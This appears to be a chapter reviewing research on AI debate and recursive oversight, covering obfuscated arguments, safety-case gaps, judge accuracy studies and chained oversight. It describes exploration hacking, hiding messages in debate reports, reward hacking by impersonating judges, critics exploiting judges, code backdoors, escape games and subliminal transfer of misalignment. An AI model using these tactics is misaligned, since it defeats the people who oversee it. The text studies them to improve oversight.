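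A dishonest debater can build a flawed argument that is hard to refute. It repeatedly picks subclaims that are probably true if its answer is right and have an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. With ten independent subclaims of this kind, the chance that all of them are true is only 1 in 1,024 when the answer is wrong, so the argument almost certainly contains a falsehood. But even the debater that wrote the argument doesn't know where the falsehood is. The honest opponent can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest opponent can also say about a sound argument.

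Searching at random doesn't help much. If every claim splits into ten and the debate goes four levels deep, the argument has 10,000 endpoints, and a challenger that guesses will find a single false one about once in 10,000 debates. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate is reliable only for arguments short enough for a random search to succeed, or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They doubted that many important decisions have arguments of either kind.

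### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) respond by having the second debater, now called the estimator, assign probabilities instead of finding the mistake. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims, and the estimator states how likely each one is to be true. The prover then has to pick a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debaters repeat this process on that subclaim, and in the last round a person judges a claim small enough to check.

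In each round, the prover earns a reward if it correctly predicts how the estimator's new probabilities will conflict with its previous probability. In the last round, the human judgment replaces the new probabilities. The rewards grow from round to round, so an estimator that misstates a probability early loses more than it gained when it eventually contradicts itself or the judge.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and if it does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains almost no reward from obfuscation.

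The same reply also works against some honest arguments. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, an estimator can give each a 10% chance of being wrong and reject the conclusion. The protocol cannot distinguish this case from the dishonest one, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest prover's argument to be stable. If each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have probability at most ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number and a smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

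An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ of 10, because a 1% doubt about each subclaim can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion. The claim that most studies find a drug effective, when 8 out of 12 do, has a ρ of 4. Two of the eight would have to be wrong to make the claim false. If two chosen at random were always wrong, each of the eight would have a 25% chance of error and the conclusion would have a 100% chance, which is four times as high.

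With this condition, the main theorem has two parts:

- **Completeness:** A prover that knows the correct answers to all its subclaims and argues in a stable way can secure a minimum average reward against any estimator.
- **Soundness:** For every prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low unless its answers are usually correct. The estimator needs only a limited amount of computation beyond the prover's own, and this part holds whether or not the argument is stable.

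An unstable argument can thus keep developers from getting a correct answer, but it doesn't help a dishonest prover. Like the file system that stored only encrypted documents, stability is outside the trusted base for one claim (that dishonesty doesn't benefit a prover) but inside it for another (that the system will answer the question).

The soundness result only concerns average rewards in training, so it doesn't guarantee a correct verdict in every debate. The bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2 to the power of 3*q*, where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. More importantly, the proof constructs the estimator by a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, which developers don't have. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but developers have to rely on ordinary training to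 find one. Under the rules, the software that runs the debate must also provide "trusted randomness" and a copy of the prover that answers the last question without seeing the rest of the debate.

We also have to trust the proof. In a footnote to the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem. The preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others. The corrected definition uses the chance that each subclaim is true on its own. Three researchers who are now among the paper's authors found and fixed the mistake. Anyone who had cited the earlier theorem as evidence of safety would have been relying on a proof that didn't work.

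Machine checking can reduce this risk. For the 2023 version of debate, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras wrote their main theorem about uncertain human judgments in Lean, a proof assistant like the one used for seL4. A reader therefore only has to judge whether the definitions describe real debates.

### A safety case with blanks

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else a developer would have to show. Most of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They imagined an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own research and worries that the agent might sabotage it. The agent works in a data center with no outside connection. It receives a question, runs for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the company resets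 the data center. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Its error rate stays low while it is in use, because the company keeps training it through debate.
4. In this setting, so few errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim is the weakest. A model could preserve some behavior by deliberately avoiding strategies that would earn more reward, so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Its scores would level off and training would look finished. Developers therefore need an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model is not passing up reward in this way.

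Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that the prover isn't holding back. Buhl and colleagues call this "a major gap" and suggest some ways to address it. One is to freeze the prover and train its opponent further. If the prover's reward barely drops, it probably wasn't holding back. Other ideas involve studying the model's internal computations. Buhl and colleagues also admit that they treat exploration hacking as the main obstacle mostly on a hunch.

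For the second claim, they compare debate with an imaginary process that follows every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge decide each one. Running this process would take far too much work, but they expect that it would usually reach the truth. Debate is supposed to give the same answers with much less work. The claim therefore depends on the proof that debate gives the same answers, on the judges, and on the imaginary process being right. Buhl and colleagues point out that the process could be wrong if a debater defines a word differently in different subclaims, because a judge who sees only one of them wouldn't notice. Cross-examination catches this trick, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

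The sketch is hypothetical, so its evidence is mostly a description of what a developer would need to collect.

| Part that the case relies on | Evidence in the sketch |
|---|---|
| Exploration hacking is the main obstacle to good play | Left blank |
| Exploration guarantees | No known method |
| The debate rules defeat obfuscated arguments | A mathematical proof, still to come when the sketch appeared |
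| Small errors don't change the conclusions (stability) | Left blank |
| Human judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates, still to be run |
| The simulated judge copies people faithfully | Tests that it is unable to deceive, which may not work for very capable judges |
| Continued training keeps the error rate low | A short argument, if the company sets up the training correctly |
| The setting tolerates some errors | An analysis of how sabotage could happen, still to be done |

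Random mistakes by the judges should average out over training, but shared biases would not. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts. Existing experiments suggest that debate helps judges mainly when the debaters have information the judges lack.

For the fourth claim, the limit on errors has to hold in each run, not just on average. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions between resets and 0.1% of its actions are bad. If those bad actions were spread evenly, each run would have two, and sabotage that takes 20 would almost never succeed. But the agent would have the same average if it took 200 bad actions in one run out of 100 and none in the rest. Buhl and colleagues add that the runs must not be able to coordinate, which is why the company resets the data center. They also say that the argument would fail in a setting where one or two errors could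 do great harm.

The paper concludes that nobody could make a strong safety case from this sketch with current techniques. The sketch is still one of the most useful documents about debate because it shows critics exactly which parts of the argument are missing.

### Winning honestly for another purpose

All of these guarantees concern whether the answer is true. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) showed in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can give a true answer, win, and still use the debate for another purpose. There are usually several good arguments for a true claim, and the debater chooses which of them the judge sees. In their example, a debater assigned to show that a bridge is unsafe does so, but it picks evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, although nobody asked about the cause.

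Holland and colleagues studied this mathematically, using the 2023 version of debate. At each step the prover reports a probability, which it can only estimate, so the rules have to allow a small error. A prover with a hidden message can shift each report slightly up or down to encode it. If each shift is small enough, an honest challenger has no grounds to object, and the prover wins about as often as it would have without the shifts. But the judge sees many reports, which together can reveal the message. The amount revealed grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the shift, until the whole message is revealed.

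The remedy is to let the challenger object to a pattern of reports as well as to a single one. The judge averages the prover's errors over the last *W* steps. Because averaging tends to cancel honest errors but not deliberate shifts, the test can detect shifts about √*W* times smaller than a one-step test could. An honest prover with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, and a prover whose shifts are large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time.

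The averaging test makes the judge do more work, and smaller shifts still get through. *W* must be greater than 256 for the paper's bounds to guarantee that the test catches shifts the old rules let pass. The test also addresses only this one way of hiding a message. A debater could still choose, from accurate arguments about a bridge, the ones that make a particular official look bad. This doesn't matter for the claim that the answer is true, but the prover's choice of arguments is part of the trusted base for the claim that the debate is safe to read.

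### Debating the change to the training code

Suppose the company in the running example has trained its coding agent through debate. It uses a second copy of the agent to challenge the change meant to load training data faster. The challenger says that the new code skips any record with an empty label. The agent replies that there are no such records. The challenger names record 48,112, which teaches the next model to refuse a dangerous request. The engineer who acts as judge opens the record, sees that its label is empty, and rejects the change without reading the rest of the code.

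The debate is about the code, not the agent's intentions, so it has to support the broader claim that the change has no serious flaw of any kind. The table lists what that claim relies on and which of those things the company could do without.

| Trusted part | Why it is on the list | Could the company remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Stated by Chen and colleagues | Only for claims that survive some wrong judgments |
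| Human judge | Stated by Irving and colleagues | No |
| Simulated judge | Stated by Buhl and colleagues | Yes, if people judge every debate |
| Records and code shown to the judge | Stated by Irving and colleagues | No, but the judge can fetch them directly |
| Software that runs the debate | Inferred from the rules | No, but it can be small and well tested |
| Exploration guarantee | Stated by Buhl and colleagues | Partly, by holding a judged debate on every change |
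| Proof that the rules work | Inferred from the corrected error | Mostly, by machine checking; the definitions remain |

Removing the challenger would help most, because two copies of one model may share the same blind spots or hidden aim. Chen and colleagues show that a single prover can be enough when the result is robust, meaning it would stay the same even if a small share of the human judgments behind it were wrong. The judge can then check a random sample of those judgments. If errors in 1% of the judgments would not change the result, a dishonest prover has to falsify more than 1% to change it, and 500 random checks will find at least one false judgment more than 99% of the time. Some of their protocols also assume that the prover cannot break certain cryptography.

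However, Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that no such method works for every computation. If the result depends on every judgment, the judge has to check them all. The company's claim depends on every judgment in this way, because a back door may take only one line, so being right about 99% of the code isn't enough. For the same reason, the claim is a poor fit for prover-estimator debate, which rejects arguments that one false step can overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a programmer could argue from many overlapping tests instead, so that no single test is decisive. That would work for ordinary bugs, but a back door that opens only for a secret password would pass every test that doesn't include the password.

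The company is therefore likely to keep the challenger and has to ask why the challenger would point out a flaw. Training gives it a reason to, by rewarding it for doing so. But if the agent is trying to get the flaw into the next model, the challenger, as its copy, may be trying to do the same, and both may have learned to leave that kind of flaw unmentioned. An engineer who judges a debate on every change would see nothing unusual, because the debate looks the same whether the challenger found no flaw or withheld one.

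## How reliable is the judge of a debate?

Debate depends on its judge even when both debaters play perfectly, so several research teams have measured how often judges get the answer right. They use questions whose answers they know but the judges don't. In most earlier experiments, judges read debates between people or models that had no special training in debate. In 2026 researchers also trained models to win debates. This is a harder test of the judge because the debaters learn which mistakes the judge makes.

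### Random errors and systematic errors

If a judge gives the wrong verdict in one debate out of five, at random, a true answer beats a false one 80% of the time, so training still favors true answers. Developers can also have the judge read each debate several times and average the verdicts. But if the judge makes no random errors and instead believes any answer that comes with a long calculation, reading the debate again produces the same wrong verdict, and training teaches the debaters to add long calculations.

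Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute examine this problem in *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight*. They assume that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions. If μ describes how often each question *x* comes up, the assumption is

Pr(the judge is wrong about *x*) ≤ ε, for *x* drawn from μ.

Debaters influence which questions come up, so they can learn to steer toward the ones the judge gets wrong, just as a hostile coding agent could introduce only flaws that its reviewer misses. The assumption therefore has to hold for the questions that trained debaters raise. Developers can collect those questions by running the debaters, but they often lack the true answers, as one reader of the post objected.

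The institute's researchers suggest letting one debater overturn the judge's answers to a fraction ε of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other can then win only with an argument that would still succeed if the judge got any fraction ε of the answers wrong.

### How well people judge

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked human judges questions about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The judges were wrong in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, where a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. In most of the debates they got wrong, the debater with the right answer had argued poorly, often by choosing its quotations badly. In a similar experiment, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, found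 that judges often ended debates too early, overlooked a clear argument or trusted a false intuition.

Debate can help a judge simply by letting the debaters quote text the judge hasn't seen. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technical subjects. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair, in three turns of at most 100 words. Each judge chose a statement before and after the debate. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

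Five experiments involved 507 people in total. In the single-judge debate experiment, 92 people answered a question, read a debate, and then answered the same question again. The number of correct answers rose from 38 (41.3%) to 53 (57.6%). In the consultancy experiment, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. Debate corrected some false beliefs, but the judges were still wrong 42% of the time on questions with only two possible answers.

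Verdicts were right more often when the judges were confident. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges from two of the experiments, 61.3% of all verdicts were right. Of the verdicts given with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100, 75.0% were right, but these made up only 27.6% of the total.

Those debaters had not been trained to exploit their judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric alone can affect a verdict. They generated 68 debates about four detective stories. In each, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side used extra length, technical jargon, logical fallacies, or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's thinking. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

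The devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A side that would otherwise win half its debates would win about 59% if it used a device. The estimates for the four devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but too few people judged each device to establish its effect separately.

Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it had swayed at least one of six AI models and moved none the other way. The result therefore applies to rhetoric selected for its persuasiveness, which training would also select for. Only 30% of the judges could tell which side had used a rhetorical device. Those judges were less likely to side with it (48%, compared with 63% of the rest).

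Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each of the four stories always used the same speaking order, so part of that gap may reflect differences between the stories. Developers could cancel an order effect by running each debate in both orders, whereas the effect of rhetoric is harder to cancel.

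A judge may also know which answer the model prefers, as an engineer does when an agent submits a change. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people to answer hard questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. The participants knew it was usually right. Reading arguments for both answers helped them when the model was wrong but did not improve their accuracy overall. In a second study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

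### Groups of judges

When Carro and colleagues combined people's separate verdicts by majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In other groups, discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterward. The voting results come from regrouping people who had judged in other experiments, so they need a separate test.

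Groups of AI judges gained less. Carro and colleagues prompted some members of each group to hold a true general belief and the others a false one. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted, their accuracy went from 50.5% to 53.8%, which is within the range of chance. When the three had to agree, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Judges in the minority changed their answers 53.8% of the time, and judges in the majority only 5.1%. Even when they didn't have to agree, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one (25.8% against 17.7%). Seven judges did no better than three.

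Mixed groups did better. Seven judges from five models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion. Their prompts also gave them different personal backgrounds, so the benefit may not come from mixing models. Still, the contrast fits the distinction between random and systematic errors, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes and confirm one another's.

### When a debate helps an AI judge

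Carro and colleagues also tested single AI judges without giving them any beliefs. The table compares some of them with the human judges.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
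| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People's accuracy improved the most, but most of the models were far more accurate than people both before and after the debate, probably because their training data included the relevant facts. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who learns from a debate than of who would be the better judge. Debate can also make a small model less accurate, as when Gemma lost 25 points by reading arguments from a much stronger model.

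An AI judge can also fail to use good criticism. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) examines 12 debates about logic problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. It traces 11 of the errors to the judge's faulty logic, although the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps. In their version of debate, a strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a copy of that model then decides whether to agree, and a weaker model judges. In May 2026 they reported that debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In June they added mathematics problems and reported, in *When Does Debate Help a Weak Judge?*, that debate beat consultancy in five of eight. In those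 five, the average of the judge's accuracies on correct and wrong solutions rose by 5.8 to 14.3 points.

Most of the benefit came from catching wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings of the May paper, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. This matters in training because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

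Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarizing them. Yet even the judges that benefited relied heavily on the critic. In the stronger of two pairings of Qwen models, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of solutions it labeled correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because critics tend to be wrong about the hardest problems. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is often "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion, and these critics had no reason to deceive it.

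### Training against the judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested what happens to an AI judge when debaters train against it. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model's verdicts supply the reward. The Google DeepMind researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that they never updated. The judge assessed each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favorable verdicts. The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress.

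In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. This is reward hacking, or earning a high score by exploiting errors in the scoring. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 during training. Averaging eight verdicts did not help, because the impersonation worked on the judge each time.

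In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticize its own solutions before the judge voted. If the solution earned a reward of *r*, the critique earned 1 − *r*. The judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. The baseline peaked at 72.6%, and training on the true answers reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

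of the gap. Two percentage points is a small gain, and it rests on four debate runs, three baseline runs and a single run with the true answers. The stability is more valuable. Without true answers, developers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training.

These results depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, the critiques grew longer and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, enforced by a penalty, prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will usually lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrain them in some way.

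The limit therefore belongs to the trusted base. If developers set it too high, the critic can overwhelm the judge even when every other part works as before, and if they set it too low, the critic can't explain a subtle error. No theorem gives the right limit, and one that suits one judge and task may not suit another. With a limit of 150 words, the critic already used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate. Kenton and colleagues could check their choice of limit against the true answers. When the true answers aren't available, developers might notice a critic that wins almost every debate, but an honest critic would do the same if most of the solutions were wrong.

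In *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on competition mathematics, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge, and let the critic speak last. The critic learned to harshly denounce every solution. In the longer format, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. As the critic gained an advantage, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions, even though the solver's accuracy kept rising.

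That can happen because training responds to differences in reward. Suppose the attacks cut a correct solution's chance of winning from 90% to 40% and a wrong solution's from 30% to 10%. Correct solutions still earn more, so the solver still improves. But the same judge would be nearly useless for deciding whether to accept a particular solution. Wells and colleagues ran each format only once, so the pattern needs to be replicated.

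Two further experiments by Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge limits what debate can achieve. A critic trained on the true answers learned to label solutions well, but one trained to convince the judge of the truth improved only slowly. On a smaller set of problems, the ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. Their explanation is that a judge's weaknesses may be the same on every problem, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics.

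More debate can partly make up for a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answers to 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge. When the solver could reply to the critique, its accuracy came close to what it had been with the normal judge.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) replaced training with a method that takes less compute, generating many solutions and picking those the judge scored highest. On programming problems, this lowered accuracy when the judge worked alone, but adding an untrained critic fixed that. Picking the strongest critiques as well made almost no difference. In early tests by Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, however, a critic that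 did not train alongside the solver brought no benefit. Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions and put much less optimization pressure on the judge, so the DeepMind result is probably the better guide to real training.

### Can models replace human judges?

Training requires far more verdicts than people can give. Wells and colleagues ran 512 debates in each training step, or 51,200 in 100 steps. Liu and colleagues allowed 15 minutes for a session, and at that rate people would need 12,800 hours to judge all of those debates. Models will therefore have to give most of the verdicts, and developers need to decide what people should still check.

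The evidence doesn't show whether people or AI models are better judges in general. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found people more accurate than AI judges in every format they tried. Most of the newer models that Carro and colleagues tested were more accurate than people, though people learned more from the debates. None of these teams trained debaters against human judges, so nobody knows how quickly people's accuracy would decline under such training. The 8.6-point effect of rhetoric suggests that trained debaters would have a weakness to exploit.

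An AI judge stays the same throughout training, and the debaters can try arguments on it many thousands of times, so a trick that works once will probably keep working. Human judges differ from one another and may learn to recognize the trick. But developers can test an AI judge on thousands of questions with known answers, before and after training, which they could not do with a person.

Wells and colleagues suggest developers may want to use the strongest available models as judges, since new models seem no less aligned than older ones. They would be confident in this only for tasks where people can settle the smallest disputed claims, because developers can then train the judge to settle them at least as well as people do. A stronger judge should make fewer mistakes, but developers then rely on its alignment as well as its skill. If the judge comes from the same model family as the debaters,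 as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues, it may also share their blind spots.

The company with the coding agent could use an AI judge for training and still keep people involved. After each round of training, it could plant known flaws in some changes, have the agent defend those changes, and count how many the judge accepts. Engineers could judge a random sample of the same debates without knowing the AI judge's verdicts. These checks would show whether the judge was getting worse at catching flaws like the planted ones, but not other kinds. The red team's tests have the same limit.

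## Does recursive oversight need more trust at each step?

A debate helps only while someone can judge it. Recursive oversight is meant to make the judge more capable as the models improve. People check a model they can still evaluate, that model helps them check a more capable one, and the process repeats. Debate can serve as one of these steps, but in most versions the models assist the overseer instead of debating each other.

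### Three ways to build a stronger overseer

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification for tasks too complicated for people to demonstrate or judge. It builds the answer to a hard problem out of answers to easier ones. In a simple version from *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), a person works with a model, M, and the two together form Amp(M), short for amplified M. Each round has four steps:

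1. The person receives a question and splits it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of M answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training teaches M to give the same answer as Amp(M) without the person. Researchers call this step distillation.

The improved M then replaces the old one, so the next round's team can handle harder questions. The team also inspects M whenever training changes it. OpenAI describes the intended result as a fully automated system that can solve tasks with many parts, although nobody could supply a direct training signal for those tasks at the start.

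Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) started from a different training method in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. A reward model learns from people's feedback to predict how good they would find a result, and its predictions are used as the reward for training another model, the agent. In recursive reward modeling, as *AI Alignment* (2023) explains, people train the first agent on their own feedback alone. That agent helps them evaluate the next agent on more complex tasks, so each level relies on feedback from the level below. For example, an agent that finds bugs could help an engineer grade an agent that writes whole programs. An agent trained to maximize reward may find solutions that a team would never have thought of, including ways to fool the reward model, while a model that imitates the team can at best match it.

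*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies the pattern behind such proposals, which it calls nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a stronger, untrusted one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next.

### Why retired models stay in the trusted base

Suppose the company in the running example is on its fifth coding agent. Engineers checked Agent 1 themselves, Agent 1 helped them check Agent 2, and so on. Agent 4 now helps them review a change that Agent 5 has made to the training code. The company shut down Agents 1 to 3 long ago.

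The assurance from Agent 4's review relies on every agent so far, because the company's evidence that Agent 4 does its job comes from a check by Agent 3, and its evidence about Agent 3 comes from Agent 2. If Agent 1 approved a successor with a hidden aim, that successor could have approved another like itself, and every later approval would be worthless. Thompson's back door persisted in much the same way after the altered source code was removed. Each step adds another agent to trust unless the company finds evidence about Agent 4 that doesn't depend on its predecessors.

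The trusted base also includes the way people divide the work. Suppose the engineer splits a long change into thirty pieces and gives each to a copy of Agent 4 to review. One piece stops the program from logging examples that have no label. Another piece, in a different file, deletes every example that isn't in the log. Each of these two pieces is harmless alone, so the copies reviewing them can correctly report that they are fine, but together they delete training data. Someone has to notice that the pieces interact, and the copies can't because each sees only one piece.

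Distillation adds the risk that the new model doesn't copy the team accurately. Small errors can also compound from one round to the next. Suppose an answer is correct only if ten smaller answers are all correct, and the person combining them can't tell which are wrong. If the first model is right 99% of the time, its team is right 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of the time. A perfect copy of that team, used in the same way, gives a team that is right only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. The method works only if people can catch errors when they combine the answers or can divide the work so that one error doesn't make the result wrong.

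| Trusted part | How its failure could break the claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People who trained the first model | They reward a mistake that later models copy | Inferred from the role of human feedback in *AI Alignment* |
| Every earlier overseer | It approves a successor with a hidden aim | Stated by Engels and colleagues, who require every step to succeed |
| Division into smaller tasks | The flaw exists only in the combination | Inferred |
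| Distillation | The new model differs from the team it copies | Inferred |
| Current overseer | It misses the flaw in the change | Stated by Engels and colleagues |

### The odds that every step succeeds

Engels and colleagues treat each step as a game between an overseer and a model that is trying to get past it. They borrow the Elo rating system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H is the rating of the model it oversees, the overseer wins with probability

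p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A chain of *n* steps succeeds only if the overseer wins every one, so its probability of success is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

Each model also has a rating for general ability. Suppose the strongest model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's skill at both overseeing and evading (slopes of 1). Let *D* be the strongest model's lead at the task itself, meaning its rating as an evader minus the first overseer's rating as an overseer. If the company divides the climb into *n* equal steps, the evader's lead at every step is

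E_H − E_G = *D* − 400 + 400/*n*.

The table gives the chance that the whole chain succeeds for two values of *D*.

| Number of steps | Strongest model leads by 400 at the task | The two are level at the task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 30.6% |

Suppose an overseer and an evader of equal general ability are evenly matched, and the strongest model leads its overseer by 400 points. In a single step, the overseer has a 9.1% chance of winning. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points raises its chance at each step to 24.0%, but oversight has to succeed at both, and the chance of that is only 0.240 × 0.240, or 5.8%. Whenever equal ability means an even match, a chain is worse than a single step.

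The task favors the overseer by 400 points when the overseer and the system it oversees have equal general ability. Crossing a 400-point gap in general ability in a single step cancels that advantage and leaves even odds. With two steps, the overseer wins each with probability 76.0%, and both with probability 57.7%. With four, the probability rises to 84.9% per step but falls to 52.0% for all four. Shorter steps make each overseer's task easier but require more overseers to succeed. Even on a task that greatly favors overseers, Engels and colleagues' formula puts the best number of steps for a 400-point gap at about 2.3.

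They then measured ratings in four games between language models, fitted lines to the results, and calculated how well the best chain would do across a 400-point gap:

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss and vote to find the hidden killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a back door in a short program | 10.0% |
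| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks best only because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Backdoor Code is closest to the company's problem. The attacker had to write a back door that passed the program's tests, produced a wrong output on an input of the attacker's choice, and escaped the reviewer's notice. More capable models more often wrote back doors that worked, but the ones that worked were no better hidden.

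These percentages are poor forecasts for a real company. Engels and colleagues measured single steps, then calculated the results for chains by assuming that the steps are independent and that ratings keep rising along the fitted lines. They prompted models to play the attacker, and many of the back doors would have been obvious to a person. The calculation also assumes that every model in the chain tries to evade oversight, though an overseer would have nothing to catch in a model with no hidden aim.

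The comparison between games is more useful than the percentages because a company can improve its chances of successful oversight by choosing a form in which extra ability helps the overseer more than the system being overseen. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than reviewers did.

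### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Models can inherit a flaw even if nobody intended it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which one agent rewrote a second agent's instructions to raise the second agent's test scores. Some of the tests were contaminated, which led the first agent to add an instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions of the second agent inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tests. In that case, an engineer could at least have found the flaw by reading the instructions.

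In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found a less visible route, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered out anything that referred to the trait and trained a student model on the remaining numbers, and the student came to prefer owls. They also found that misaligned teachers could pass on their misalignment through numbers, code and written reasoning.

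Filtering by meaning doesn't prevent this. In experiments with paraphrased text, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a preference for dolphins rose by about 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by about 18 when it contradicted the preference.

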